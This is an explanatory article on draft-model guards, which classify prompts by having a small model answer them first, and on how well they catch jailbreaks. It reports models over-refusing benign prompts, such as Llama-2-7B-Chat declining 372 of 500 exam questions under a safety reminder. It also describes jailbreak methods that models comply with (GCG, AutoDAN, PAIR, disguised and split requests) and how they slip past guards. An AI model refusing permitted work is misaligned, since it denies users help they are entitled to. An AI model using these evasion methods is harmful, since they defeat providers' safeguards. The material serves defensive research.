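# Using language models' draft responses to classify unsafe prompts

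## Jailbreaks, guards and the idea of a draft answer

A draft-model guard is a safety filter for services that run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. When a user sends a prompt, a much smaller and cheaper language model answers it first, usually several times. A classifier reads these draft answers, which the user never sees, and the main model receives the prompt only if the drafts look safe. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a guard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. They wanted to fix a weakness in earlier filters that starts with how language models learn to refuse.

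### How models refuse, and how people get round it

A language model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it receives, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. When asked how to make a bomb, a model trained this way will normally reply that it is sorry but cannot help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal training as the most common approach to safety, but one that can remain shallow and brittle.

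*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) demonstrates the brittleness of refusal training with two versions of one question, put to OpenAI's o3. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that asked outright how to light the charge. Refusal training had taught it to go by apparent intent, which was all that differed between the two.

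Nobody was attacking o3 in that test, but attackers look for such gaps. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user's own prompt aims to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse to give. People write some of these prompts by hand, and NIST's catalogue of manual tricks includes role play, odd encodings and translation into less common languages.

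Programs can also search for jailbreaks. Cai and colleagues used three automated attacks to generate 30,000 jailbreak prompts from 50 harmful requests. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), attaches a string of tokens to the request and adjusts the string using a model's gradients until the model tends to begin its answer by agreeing. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate prompts and keeps the most successful, to produce attacks that look less suspicious than GCG's. PAIR has one language model rewrite the request repeatedly while another judges how fully the target model complies.

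### Reading the prompt, or reading the answer too

Refusal training sometimes fails, so providers add guards. A guard is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe and is separate from the target model (the large model that serves users). The standard example is Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta that was trained further on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 examples labelled by Meta's own testers, with the rest kept for evaluation. Its input is a task description, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.

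The same guard model can judge either the user's prompt or the chat model's answer, depending on the task description, and the two verdicts may differ. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chat model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. For the newer Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to supply only the prompt when the guard is judging a prompt, but to supply both when it is judging an answer, because the prompt gives the answer its context.

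A prompt-only guard classifies a prompt without using an answer to it. Cai and colleagues call this a pre-model guard because it runs before the target model does. A prompt-and-answer guard receives both the prompt and an answer. When the answer is the target model's own, Cai and colleagues call the guard a post-model guard.

Prompt-only guards take little compute. In timings by Cai and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 rejected a bad prompt in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, without the target model running. But these guards have more trouble with disguised requests. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared guards on prompts that ask for things directly and on prompts that wrap the request in jailbreak tactics. It used F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 on the direct prompts and 46.1 on the disguised ones.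 Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts made for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's large open models.

Newer guards have the same difficulty, though not always to the same degree. Several of the harmful prompts missed by the guard *GLiGuard* (May 2026) hide the request in elaborate fiction or give the model a persona to play. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports 366, 411 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests, for three models respectively, that the model answered and that neither Llama Guard 3 nor a monitor of the model's internal activity flagged.

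Waiting for the answer gives the guard more to go on, but the target model has to write that answer first, even for prompts that the guard will then block. With Llama Guard 2 as a post-model guard, Cai and colleagues measured up to 8.8 seconds to catch an attack on one target, Phi-3-medium, and more than 334 seconds on another, Qwen1.5-72B. They ran everything on a single GPU, and a commercial provider would take far less than 334 seconds, so the absolute figure means little. On any hardware, though, the guard has to wait for the answer, and the large model uses compute to write it even if the user never sees it.

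A weak guard lets many attacks through even when it checks answers as well as prompts. Rao and colleagues filtered both the prompts to Tulu-2, an open chat model with little resistance to jailbreaks, and its answers, then attacked it with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts. Without a filter, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded. Llama Guard 2 reduced that only to 53.1%, while their own guard, WildGuard, reduced it to 2.4%.

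### The fake news story

In one example from the study by Cai and colleagues, adding a model's answer to the prompt changed a guard's label from safe to unsafe. The prompt asks for a fake news story that spreads misinformation and causes panic. The request is in plain English, crudely disguised with half-grammatical filler. Llama Guard 2 labelled the prompt alone safe. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered it with a numbered list that covered a sensational headline, a plausible topic to distort, and invented statistics and experts. Given both the prompt and this list, Llama Guard 2 labelled the exchange unsafe.

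Cai and colleagues attribute the miss to the confusing text of machine-made jailbreak prompts, which look benign to the guard, and to the lack of an answer to supply context. That is plausible, but the guard's categories may also matter. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven categories for Llama Guard 2, from violent crimes to sexual content, and misinformation is not one of them. Even an undisguised request for fake news therefore has no clear category. An answer that describes a bogus virus outbreak, complete with fabricated experts, may look more like fraud, which is a listed category, than the request alone does. Under either explanation, the answer changed the guard's verdict, but the example cannot distinguish between the two because it doesn't include a verdict on the undisguised request.

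### Letting a small model answer first

The guard needed an answer to catch the fake news prompt, but that answer did not have to come from a model with 70 billion parameters. The draft idea is to have a much smaller model write it. One of the draft models that Cai and colleagues chose, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, roughly 1/560 as many as the target model. Its prose may be poor, but that hardly matters when only the guard reads it. If a prompt that jailbreaks the large model also jailbreaks the small one, the small model's answer will contain something that a prompt-and-answer guard can catch before the large model starts work. The provider would get some of the information available to a post-model guard while using an amount of compute closer to that of a prompt-only guard.

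Everything hangs on the "if" in that argument. Researchers call the property transfer: a jailbreak prompt made for one model also draws a harmful answer from another. Cai and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Transferability}(p) \iff c(f_{\text{orig}}(p)) \land c(f_{\text{new}}(p))$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the model the attacker targeted, $f_{\text{new}}$ is another model, and $c$ is a classifier or human judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. The symbol $\land$ means "and", so both answers have to be harmful. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from only one model, whether the small or the large one, has not transferred. The definition also depends on $c$, because a more lenient judge will find less transfer in the same pair of answers.

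Transfer first drew attention because it helped attackers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised GCG strings on small open models and then tried them on commercial systems whose workings they could not inspect. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time against Claude. Because success varied so much between models, transfer should not be treated as a fixed property of a prompt. A draft-model guard also needs transfer in the opposite direction, from the large model the attacker is targeting to a small one the attacker may not know about.

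### Misses, false alarms and two different questions

A guard misses when it lets an attack prompt through and raises a false alarm when it blocks a benign one. The miss rate is the share of attack prompts that get through, which Cai and colleagues call the defense failure rate. Instead of a false alarm rate, they report accuracy on benign prompts, the share that the guard lets through. Llama Guard 2 reached 98% accuracy with and without the answer, which means that it blocked about two harmless prompts in every hundred. Both measures are needed because a guard that blocks everything never misses an attack. Cai and colleagues also tried a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. It sometimes missed fewer attacks than the other guards, but it blocked twelve harmless prompts in every hundred.

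Before we can count a guard's misses and false alarms, we have to decide what it should have blocked. One standard is prompt harmfulness, which is whether the prompt asks for something harmful, regardless of which model answers. The other is harmful outcome, which is whether this particular model's answer is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who wants to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. The prompt is equally harmful in both conversations, but only the second has a harmful outcome.

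Mishra and colleagues then measured how often malicious prompts draw harmful answers. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another language model judge the answers. The prompts' original datasets labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5%, or 509 prompts, drew a harmful answer from at least one model. This contrast somewhat overstates the gap, because more than four in five of the malicious labels come from datasets of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful. The figures for the 509 prompts do not depend on those labels and are more informative. Of these prompts, 159 drew a harmful answer from exactly one model, and 18 did so from all seven. Nobody had optimised the prompts against these models, so the counts do not measure how well GCG or AutoDAN attacks transfer, but they do make it hard to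 assume that one model's failure predicts another's.

A draft is fairly direct evidence of whether a prompt is harmful. If a small model responds to a garbled prompt with a recipe for a hoax, the prompt probably asked for one, and the draft restates that request in a form that a guard can recognise. This inference can fail, because a weak model may also write something harmful in reply to an innocent question. The design by Cai and colleagues also treats a refusal in a draft as a sign that the prompt is harmful. Rao and colleagues label refusals separately from harm, because a refusal is harmless text whether or not the request deserved it. Their example is a model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine operation on a computer.

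A small model's draft helps predict whether the target model will produce a harmful answer only to the extent that the two models fail on the same prompts. The small model may misunderstand a clever prompt and ramble harmlessly, while the target understands it and complies. Or the small model may comply where the target would have refused or given a safe answer. Changes in training methods have made a safe answer from the target more likely. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer scored zero however useful it was, while a careful, general answer to a borderline question could still score well. If a guard blocks such a question because a much cruder model answered it badly, the user loses a reply that would have been fine.

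Cai and colleagues' formula for the miss rate follows the first view. It counts every jailbreak prompt that a guard lets through as a miss, even if the target model would have refused it.

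## How a draft-model guard works, step by step

Cai and colleagues built their guard from a draft model, a prompt-and-answer guard that labels each draft, and a voting rule that turns the labels into one decision.

### From a prompt to a decision

The draft model receives the user's prompt and returns b draft answers (20 in the main experiments). The guard then takes the drafts one at a time, each paired with the original prompt. Cai and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the guard. They also tested it alone, as a prompt-only guard and as a post-model guard, so any difference in the results should come from the drafts rather than from a better classifier.

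The draft goes into the slot where a chatbot's answer normally goes. Meta's template has Llama Guard 2 assess only the last message in that slot, so its verdict is on the draft, not the prompt. The voting rule uses this verdict but ignores the list of violated categories. Llama Guard 2 has eight billion parameters, roughly sixty times as many as either of the draft models in the main tests, so it accounts for most of the parameters in a "small model" guard.

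The voting rule works out the unsafe-draft ratio, which is the share of a prompt's drafts that the guard labels unsafe, and compares it with a threshold τ:

$$\text{aggregation}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{b}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{b} \ell_i > \tau \\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$p$ is the prompt, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the guard labels draft $i$ unsafe and 0 if it labels it safe. "True" means the prompt counts as malicious. The provider chooses τ, which must be at least 0 and less than 1. Because the inequality is strict, the guard allows a prompt whose ratio exactly equals τ. At τ = 0, a single unsafe draft is enough to block a prompt (Cai and colleagues call this "any" aggregation), and at τ = 0.5 the rule is a majority vote.

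If the result is True, the user gets a refusal and the target model never runs. If it is False, the target model answers the original prompt without seeing the drafts. In the design Cai and colleagues describe, no guard checks that answer, so the target model's own refusal training is the only remaining safeguard once a prompt gets past the vote. A provider could add a check on the answer.

### The draft models

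Cai and colleagues tried six small models in their transfer experiments and used two of them, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, in the guard. These two were among the models most vulnerable to attacks written for large models.

OPT-125M is the smallest in a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. Meta did not train it to follow instructions. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports that even the largest model in the family, with 175 billion parameters, handles direct instructions poorly. It tends to write a dialogue that starts with the instruction instead of carrying it out. OPT-125M is 1,400 times smaller, so it is unlikely to do better.

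The drafts can be poor answers, as one example from Cai and colleagues shows. An AutoDAN prompt describes a character who wants to build a bot that automates hate speech on social media. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated a sample hateful retort. OPT-125M generated a remark about how often the bot would try to kill the writer, and added "It would be the largest bot ever!" That answer wouldn't help anyone build a bot, but Cai and colleagues count it as unsafe, and the vote depends only on that classification.

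Hugging Face offers SmolLM-135M in a base version and a chat version, and Cai and colleagues do not specify which they used. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM 135M Instruct*, the developers trained the current chat version on everyday conversations, general instructions and code. None of the listed datasets is devoted to refusals. Hugging Face also warns that the models work only in English. If an attacker translates a request, the draft model might therefore produce harmless gibberish in reply to a prompt that a large multilingual model understands.

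### Why a gap is enough

For the guard to work, attack prompts must produce unsafe drafts more often than benign prompts do, by a margin wide enough for a threshold to separate them. Requiring every attack to succeed on the draft model every time would make the guard useless, because attacks that work on one model don't always work on another.

Cai and colleagues tested whether such a gap exists by generating 20 drafts per prompt with the small models and labeling them with Llama Guard 2. The attack prompts came from GCG, and the benign prompts were ordinary problem-solving tasks from the Just-Eval benchmark. For benign prompts, the ratios of unsafe drafts cluster tightly at zero whichever small model writes the drafts. For attack prompts, the ratios form a long tail. When SmolLM-135M answered prompts made for Llama-3-70B, for example, some attacks produced no unsafe drafts, while the ratios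 for the others spread over the whole range up to 1.

There is a gap between the GCG and benign prompts, but this comparison is fairly easy. The distributions cover only GCG prompts, which transfer to small models better than AutoDAN prompts do, and the benign prompts are ordinary tasks from Just-Eval, not borderline questions. A question about medication doses or lock-picking might occasionally draw an unsafe draft from a model as crude as OPT-125M, especially since *OPT* describes the largest model as prone to toxic text even after fairly innocuous prompts. Just-Eval gives little information about how far the benign cluster would spread if users asked such questions.

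If none of an attack's 20 drafts is unsafe, its ratio is 0, which does not exceed any permitted τ. Changing τ therefore cannot reduce the miss rate below the share of attacks with a ratio of 0. Only a different draft model, guard or set of drafts can lower that share.

Cai and colleagues conclude that any non-zero ratio of unsafe drafts, such as one in 20, is a strong indicator of malicious intent. Yet their main results use τ = 0.15, which lets through prompts with one, two or three unsafe drafts out of 20. Some arithmetic suggests that the claim is too strong, rather than the threshold too lax.

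### A worked example

With b = 20 drafts and a threshold of τ = 0.15, three unsafe drafts give a ratio of exactly 0.15, which does not exceed the threshold. The guard therefore blocks the prompt only if at least four drafts are unsafe.

Now suppose that each draft for a given prompt has the same chance $q$ of being unsafe, and that the drafts are independent of one another. The number of unsafe drafts then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a block is

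$$P(\text{block}) = \sum_{k=4}^{20} \binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}$$

The guard blocks an attack prompt with $q$ = 30% about 89% of the time, even though most of its drafts are harmless, so the method can tolerate imperfect transfer. It blocks an attack with $q$ = 10% only about 13% of the time, because the expected number of unsafe drafts is only two. It blocks a benign prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe draft about 0.004% of the time, or in fewer than one in 20,000 attempts.

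Under the "any" rule, the guard blocks the weak attack more often, 88% of the time. But it also blocks the benign prompt 18% of the time, because a rare accidental flag on any one of the 20 drafts is enough to block it.

The tradeoff is even worse when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks with $q$ = 10% and the rest are benign with $q$ = 1%, the "any" rule would catch about 88 attacks and reject about 18,000 benign prompts. With τ = 0.15, the guard would catch 13 attacks and reject about four benign prompts. An unsafe draft is therefore strong evidence of an attack only if a benign prompt's chance of producing one is well below 1% per draft. Real benign prompts vary in $q$, and most of those in Just-Eval are probably well below 1%, but a provider cannot assume that about every user's prompts.

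The same calculation for other values of b shows what additional drafts do:

| Chance that one draft is unsafe | τ = 0.15, b = 10 | τ = 0.15, b = 20 | τ = 0.15, b = 35 | τ = 0, b = 10 | τ = 0, b = 20 | τ = 0, b = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 89% | 97% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 13% | 13% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 0.0001% | 10% | 18% | 30% |

### What b and τ do

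Cai and colleagues varied the number of drafts, b, from 5 to 35 and τ from 0 to 1. Raising b had a negligible effect on the miss rate, except at τ = 0, where it reduced misses. Accuracy on benign prompts held steady as b rose, except at τ = 0, where it fell. This drop also counts against the claim about non-zero ratios, because it could only happen if some benign prompts produced unsafe drafts.

The table shows why τ = 0 differs from higher thresholds. For any threshold above zero, the guard in effect estimates $q$ and blocks the prompt if the estimate is larger than τ. More drafts make the estimate more precise but don't change $q$, so a prompt with $q$ well above or well below the threshold gets the same result with ten drafts as with 35. Apart from rounding effects, b matters only for prompts near the threshold. With five drafts, for instance, one unsafe draft gives a ratio of 0.2, so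 τ = 0.15 and τ = 0 are the same rule. At τ = 0, the guard blocks a prompt if any draft is unsafe, and the chance of that grows with every new draft, for both attacks and benign prompts.

The threshold has a much more direct effect. For a fixed b, the miss rate is the share of attack prompts with ratios at or below τ, and the accuracy on benign prompts is the corresponding share of benign prompts. Raising τ can therefore only increase misses and reduce false alarms. Cai and colleagues observed both effects. The miss rate rose gradually with τ and levelled off somewhere above 0.5, which they take to mean that majority voting is less effective. The levelling off also suggests that few attack prompts have ratios in the upper middle of the range, and that nearly every draft is unsafe for the attack prompts the guard still catches.

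Cai and colleagues report figures for benign accuracy that do not quite agree. In the sensitivity analysis, they write that accuracy reaches 95% at τ = 0.20 for both draft models. Their main table gives 98% without stating a threshold, but the other main results use τ = 0.15, and a lower threshold cannot give higher accuracy on the same drafts. Perhaps "reaches 95%" means "is at least 95%", or perhaps the two analyses used different drafts. The difference between two and five false alarms per hundred benign prompts would matter to a provider.

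### Twenty drafts that may be nearly the same draft

The drafts are almost certainly not independent, although the calculations above treated them as if they were. Cai and colleagues generated them by beam search with b beams. Beam search builds several texts side by side and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, notes that beam search tends to produce repetitive outputs.

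Candidates often differ by only one or two words, which is an old problem in machine translation (*Neural Machine Translation*, 2019). It also occurs in image captioning. Ordinary beam search's captions for one photograph included "A black bear standing in a grassy field" and "A black bear standing in a field of grass" (*Diverse Beam Search*, 2016). A guard that labels one of these safe will label the other safe too.

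Cai and colleagues combined beam search with top-p sampling, which picks at random among the most probable next tokens, to get more varied drafts. They do not report how often the labels of a prompt's drafts agree, so it is hard to tell how much variety this added. The intermediate ratios in the distributions do show that the drafts were not all identical.

A standard formula gives a sense of what is at stake. If every pair of labels has correlation $\rho$, then b drafts estimate the ratio about as precisely as

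$$b_{\text{eff}} = \frac{b}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

independent drafts would. With $\rho$ = 0.2, twenty drafts are worth about four. With $\rho$ = 0.5 they are worth fewer than two, and no number of additional drafts would bring the total above two. At the extreme, where all drafts are identical, the vote has no effect at all. The attack with $q$ = 30% would get blocked 30% of the time, not 89%, and the benign prompt 1% of the time, not 0.004%.

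Correlation between drafts may therefore also explain why b hardly matters. The first few drafts may have already settled the estimate, or the later ones may repeat the earlier ones. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) supports the second explanation, reporting that increasing the number of beams from 16 to 128 added few new word pairs to the output. If the estimate has settled, a provider can cut b and save compute. If the drafts are repetitive, the provider might catch more attacks by sampling each draft independently, which Cai and colleagues did not test.

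Some evidence from independent samples comes from a different set-up. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Llama 2 to answer 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, and used the share of refusals among its answers to tell the prompts apart. With the best possible threshold, accuracy was 78.0% with one answer per prompt, 81.0% with ten, and 80.5% with a hundred, so more samples soon stopped improving accuracy, even without beam search. More samples did help when Hu and colleagues allowed only 10% false alarms. A hundred answers then caught half of the toxic prompts, while one or ten caught none, because a refusal rate based on few answers can take only a few values, which leaves little choice of threshold.

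### When the draft model refuses

So far, an unsafe draft has meant harmful text, but Cai and colleagues also count refusals as a sign of harm.

Suppose a prompt asks for ransomware. If one draft attempts the code, the guard labels that draft unsafe. If another draft apologises and declines, that is also evidence that the prompt is unsafe, because it suggests that the draft model recognised the request despite any disguise. Only a draft that answers without harm or is irrelevant counts in favour of letting the prompt through.

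Counting refusals toward the ratio also lets a safety-trained small model work as the draft model. Such a model would refuse the attack in all 20 drafts. If refusals didn't count, the guard would find nothing harmful and pass the prompt to a target model that might comply. With refusals counted, the ratio is roughly the chance of harmful text plus the chance of a refusal. Safety training turns harmful drafts into refusals, so the sum may not change much.

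Cai and colleagues state this rule in one sentence and do not explain how they recognise a refusal. Llama Guard 2 would not normally flag one, because Meta's categories describe content that a model should not create, such as text that encourages violent crime, and a polite refusal fits none of them. The simplest reading is that a separate check sets $\ell_i$ to 1 when a draft is a refusal. This check could look for stock phrases, as Hu and colleagues did when they classed an answer as a refusal if it began with one of several keywords. Such lists need care because the typical wording of refusals varies a good deal from model to model, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*.

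The rule may rarely have applied in the published tests, because OPT-125M was not trained to refuse and the chat version of SmolLM-135M was trained without dedicated refusal data. It would matter more for a draft model with proper safety training, but it would also cause a new kind of false alarm.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refuse benign prompts. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12%, including a request for help with a website for debatable content and free speech. A draft-model guard that used Llama-3-8B for its drafts and counted refusals would probably have blocked that request, even if the target model would have helped.

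The models that refuse too many benign prompts are no better at resisting harmful ones. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing benign prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata-7B, which often refused benign prompts, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful prompts. These models are much larger than OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M, so the exact rates do not carry over, but a provider who picks a draft model for its caution may get more false alarms without detecting more unsafe prompts.

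The voting rule can't average this problem away either. A stray harmful phrase may appear in only one draft out of 20, but a model that is over-cautious about a topic will refuse it repeatedly. Hu and colleagues saw this with Llama 2, which apparently refused some benign prompts in all 100 samples. To keep false alarms at 1%, they would have had to set the threshold at 1.0, where the detector catches nothing. Sampling more drafts wouldn't help, because the model's real refusal rate on these prompts is close to 100%.

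Extra safety measures can make a model over-cautious. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused one of 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. With a safety reminder added to its instructions, it refused 372. A guard that used this second version as its draft model would reject most of the exam questions.

If a draft model were trained like GPT-5 to favour safe partial answers over flat refusals, the guard would miss some unsafe prompts. For example, the draft might respond to a request for ransomware with general advice on backups. That draft contains no harmful text and no refusal, so it counts as a vote for letting the prompt through.

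### How this differs from speculative decoding

Cai and colleagues call the drafting stage "speculative inference". The name is similar to speculative decoding, which also pairs a small draft model with a large target model, but uses the drafts to speed up the target's text generation.

A language model normally produces one token, a word or part of a word, per run, and each run has to wait for the previous one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, had a small model guess the next few tokens and then ran the large model once over all the guesses in parallel. The large model keeps each guessed token $x$ with probability

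$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{draft}}(x)}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model, in proportion to $\max(0, P_{\text{target}}(x) - P_{\text{draft}}(x))$.

Suppose that, for a harmful prompt, the draft model would begin with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the target model would begin with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 95% of the time. The target accepts a guess of "Sure" with probability 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. The first word is therefore "Sure" in 0.80 × 6.25% = 5% of cases and "Sorry" in the other 95%, exactly matching the target's probabilities. The probabilities match for any pair of distributions because accepted guesses contribute the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and replacements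 make up the difference. Leviathan and colleagues generated text two to three times as fast with an 11-billion-parameter model this way, without changing the distribution of its outputs.

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this guarantee with a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. The target model always chose its most probable token. Across 4,006 samples, the output was byte-for-byte identical to the output with a normal draft model. In a draft-model guard, replacing the normal draft model with the harmful one could change the decision on any prompt.

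In its basic form, speculative decoding also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, because the acceptance test compares their probabilities for the same token. A draft-model guard passes its drafts on as plain text, so Cai and colleagues could pair OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M with targets whose vocabularies were different. A bad draft wastes some compute in speculative decoding, but in the guard it can let an attack through or cause an innocent user to be refused.

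The guarantee applies only to the strict acceptance test. Some systems accept more of the draft model's tokens to run faster. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that this makes jailbreaks succeed much more often, while scores on ordinary tasks drop only a little.

Providers already use draft models to speed up generation through speculative decoding, and Cai and colleagues suggest combining this with their guard to reduce the guard's overhead. The two are hard to combine because the guard reads whole drafts before the target model starts, whereas in speculative decoding the draft model produces a few tokens at a time and the target checks each batch. *Speculative Probing* (2026) classifies prompts and outputs using the extra layers that some recent models carry for speculative decoding, which adds little overhead. *SafeSpec*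 (2026) puts a safety check inside the decoding loop, using a small classifier attached to the target model. That classifier does not depend on two models failing in the same way, but it cannot flag anything until the target has started processing the prompt.

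## What an answer tells a guard that the prompt does not

Generating drafts makes sense only if a guard judges better with a draft than with the prompt alone.

### How an answer undoes a disguise

In the fake news prompt printed by Cai and colleagues, the request appears among filler phrases such as "Theoretical chemical_reaction" and "come_in all-embracing peculiar". Llama-3-70B-Instruct opened its answer by introducing a list of details for a fake news story that spreads misinformation and causes panic. That sentence repeats the request almost word for word without the filler, so the guard no longer has to separate the two.

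Some disguised prompts split the request into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a user pastes in some computer code. The code contains several short, harmless-looking functions that each return a word or two of a forbidden question, and the user tells the model to join the words and answer the question. Such attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model first had to put the question back together.

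A draft model as small as OPT-125M probably cannot reassemble a question scattered across functions, so its drafts would contain nothing unsafe for the guard to detect.

Answers to disguised prompts can also be hard to judge. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 78.2 on answers to direct prompts but only 47.9 on answers to disguised ones, hardly better than its 46.1 on the disguised prompts themselves. Prompt and answer scores are only loosely comparable, since F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer, and harmful answers are rarer than harmful prompts in this test set. Still, if answers reliably stated the request in plain words, the gap in scores between direct and disguised prompts should have shrunk much more than it did.

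### Harmful prompts that get harmless answers

The corpus that Mishra and colleagues built from about 6,000 prompts allows a more direct test of what an answer adds. Seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, answered the prompts. After the researchers dropped 56 answers without a clear label, 41,944 prompt-answer pairs remained. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent, and labelled 1,535 answers (3.66%) harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

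Two people checked the judge's work on 1,050 pairs. The judge agreed with the first on 95% of the pairs and with the second on 93%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. But high agreement is easier to reach when most answers are harmless. The second person found only 103 harmful answers, while the first found 161 and the judge 163. By the second person's standard, the corpus would probably contain far fewer harmful answers.

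Mishra and colleagues compared these outcome labels with the prompts' original dataset labels. The two agreed on 50.46% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. If 53% of prompts are malicious and 3.66% of answers are harmful, labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on about 47% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from prompts labeled malicious that received safe answers. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled malicious were safe, but many of those prompts were injections that may never have asked for anything harmful.

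### The same guards with and without the answer

Mishra and colleagues then had five classifiers predict whether an answer was harmful. Two were general-purpose guards, Llama Guard 3 and Rao and colleagues' WildGuard. Prompt-Guard-2 and a detector based on the language model DeBERTa-v3 were small models designed to catch malicious prompts. The fifth, LAYA, was a model with a small decision-making component. Each classifier judged 6,998 test pairs twice, once from the prompt alone and once from the prompt and the full answer.

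The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each pair a score and flags the pairs whose scores exceed a threshold. Precision and recall describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful pairs flagged}}{\text{all pairs flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful pairs flagged}}{\text{all harmful pairs}}$$

A lower threshold catches more of the harmful pairs, but usually flags more safe ones too. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.036 for random scores, because about 3.6% of the pairs in the test set are harmful. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.

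| Classifier | Untuned, prompt only | Untuned, with answer | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Without further training, WildGuard rose from roughly chance level to 0.615 when it could read the answer. It could then judge the text itself instead of predicting what a model would do. With the prompt alone, it gives all seven models' answers the same score even if only one is harmful. Even a guard that flagged every answer to exactly the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model would flag about 3,560 prompt-answer pairs, of which only 1,535, or 43%, would be harmful. WildGuard's near-chance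 result therefore doesn't mean that it is bad at recognising harmful prompts.

The largest gain in the table, the fine-tuned Llama Guard's rise from 0.052 to 0.885, probably exaggerates the value of the answer. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned every classifier on prompts with answers, then withheld the answers in the prompt-only tests, which seems to have hurt Llama Guard's score badly. The other four classifiers had the same training and scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, so the prompts did contain useful information. Adding the answer raised their scores by 0.19 to 0.31, which is a better guide to its value. Even these gains may overstate it, because none of the classifiers was trained on prompts alone.

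For the same four classifiers, precision rose from 46–49% with the prompt to 58–64% with the answer. A provider that relied on the prompt would therefore have blocked more safe exchanges than harmful ones.

Cai and colleagues did not fine-tune their guard, so the untuned results are closer to their set-up. Untuned Llama Guard 3 improved when it saw the answer, but it still caught only 45% of the harmful pairs, and only 17% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. Part of the problem may be that the definitions differ. Obeying a prompt injection may count as complying with a malicious intent, but the resulting answer may not fall under any of Llama Guard's categories.

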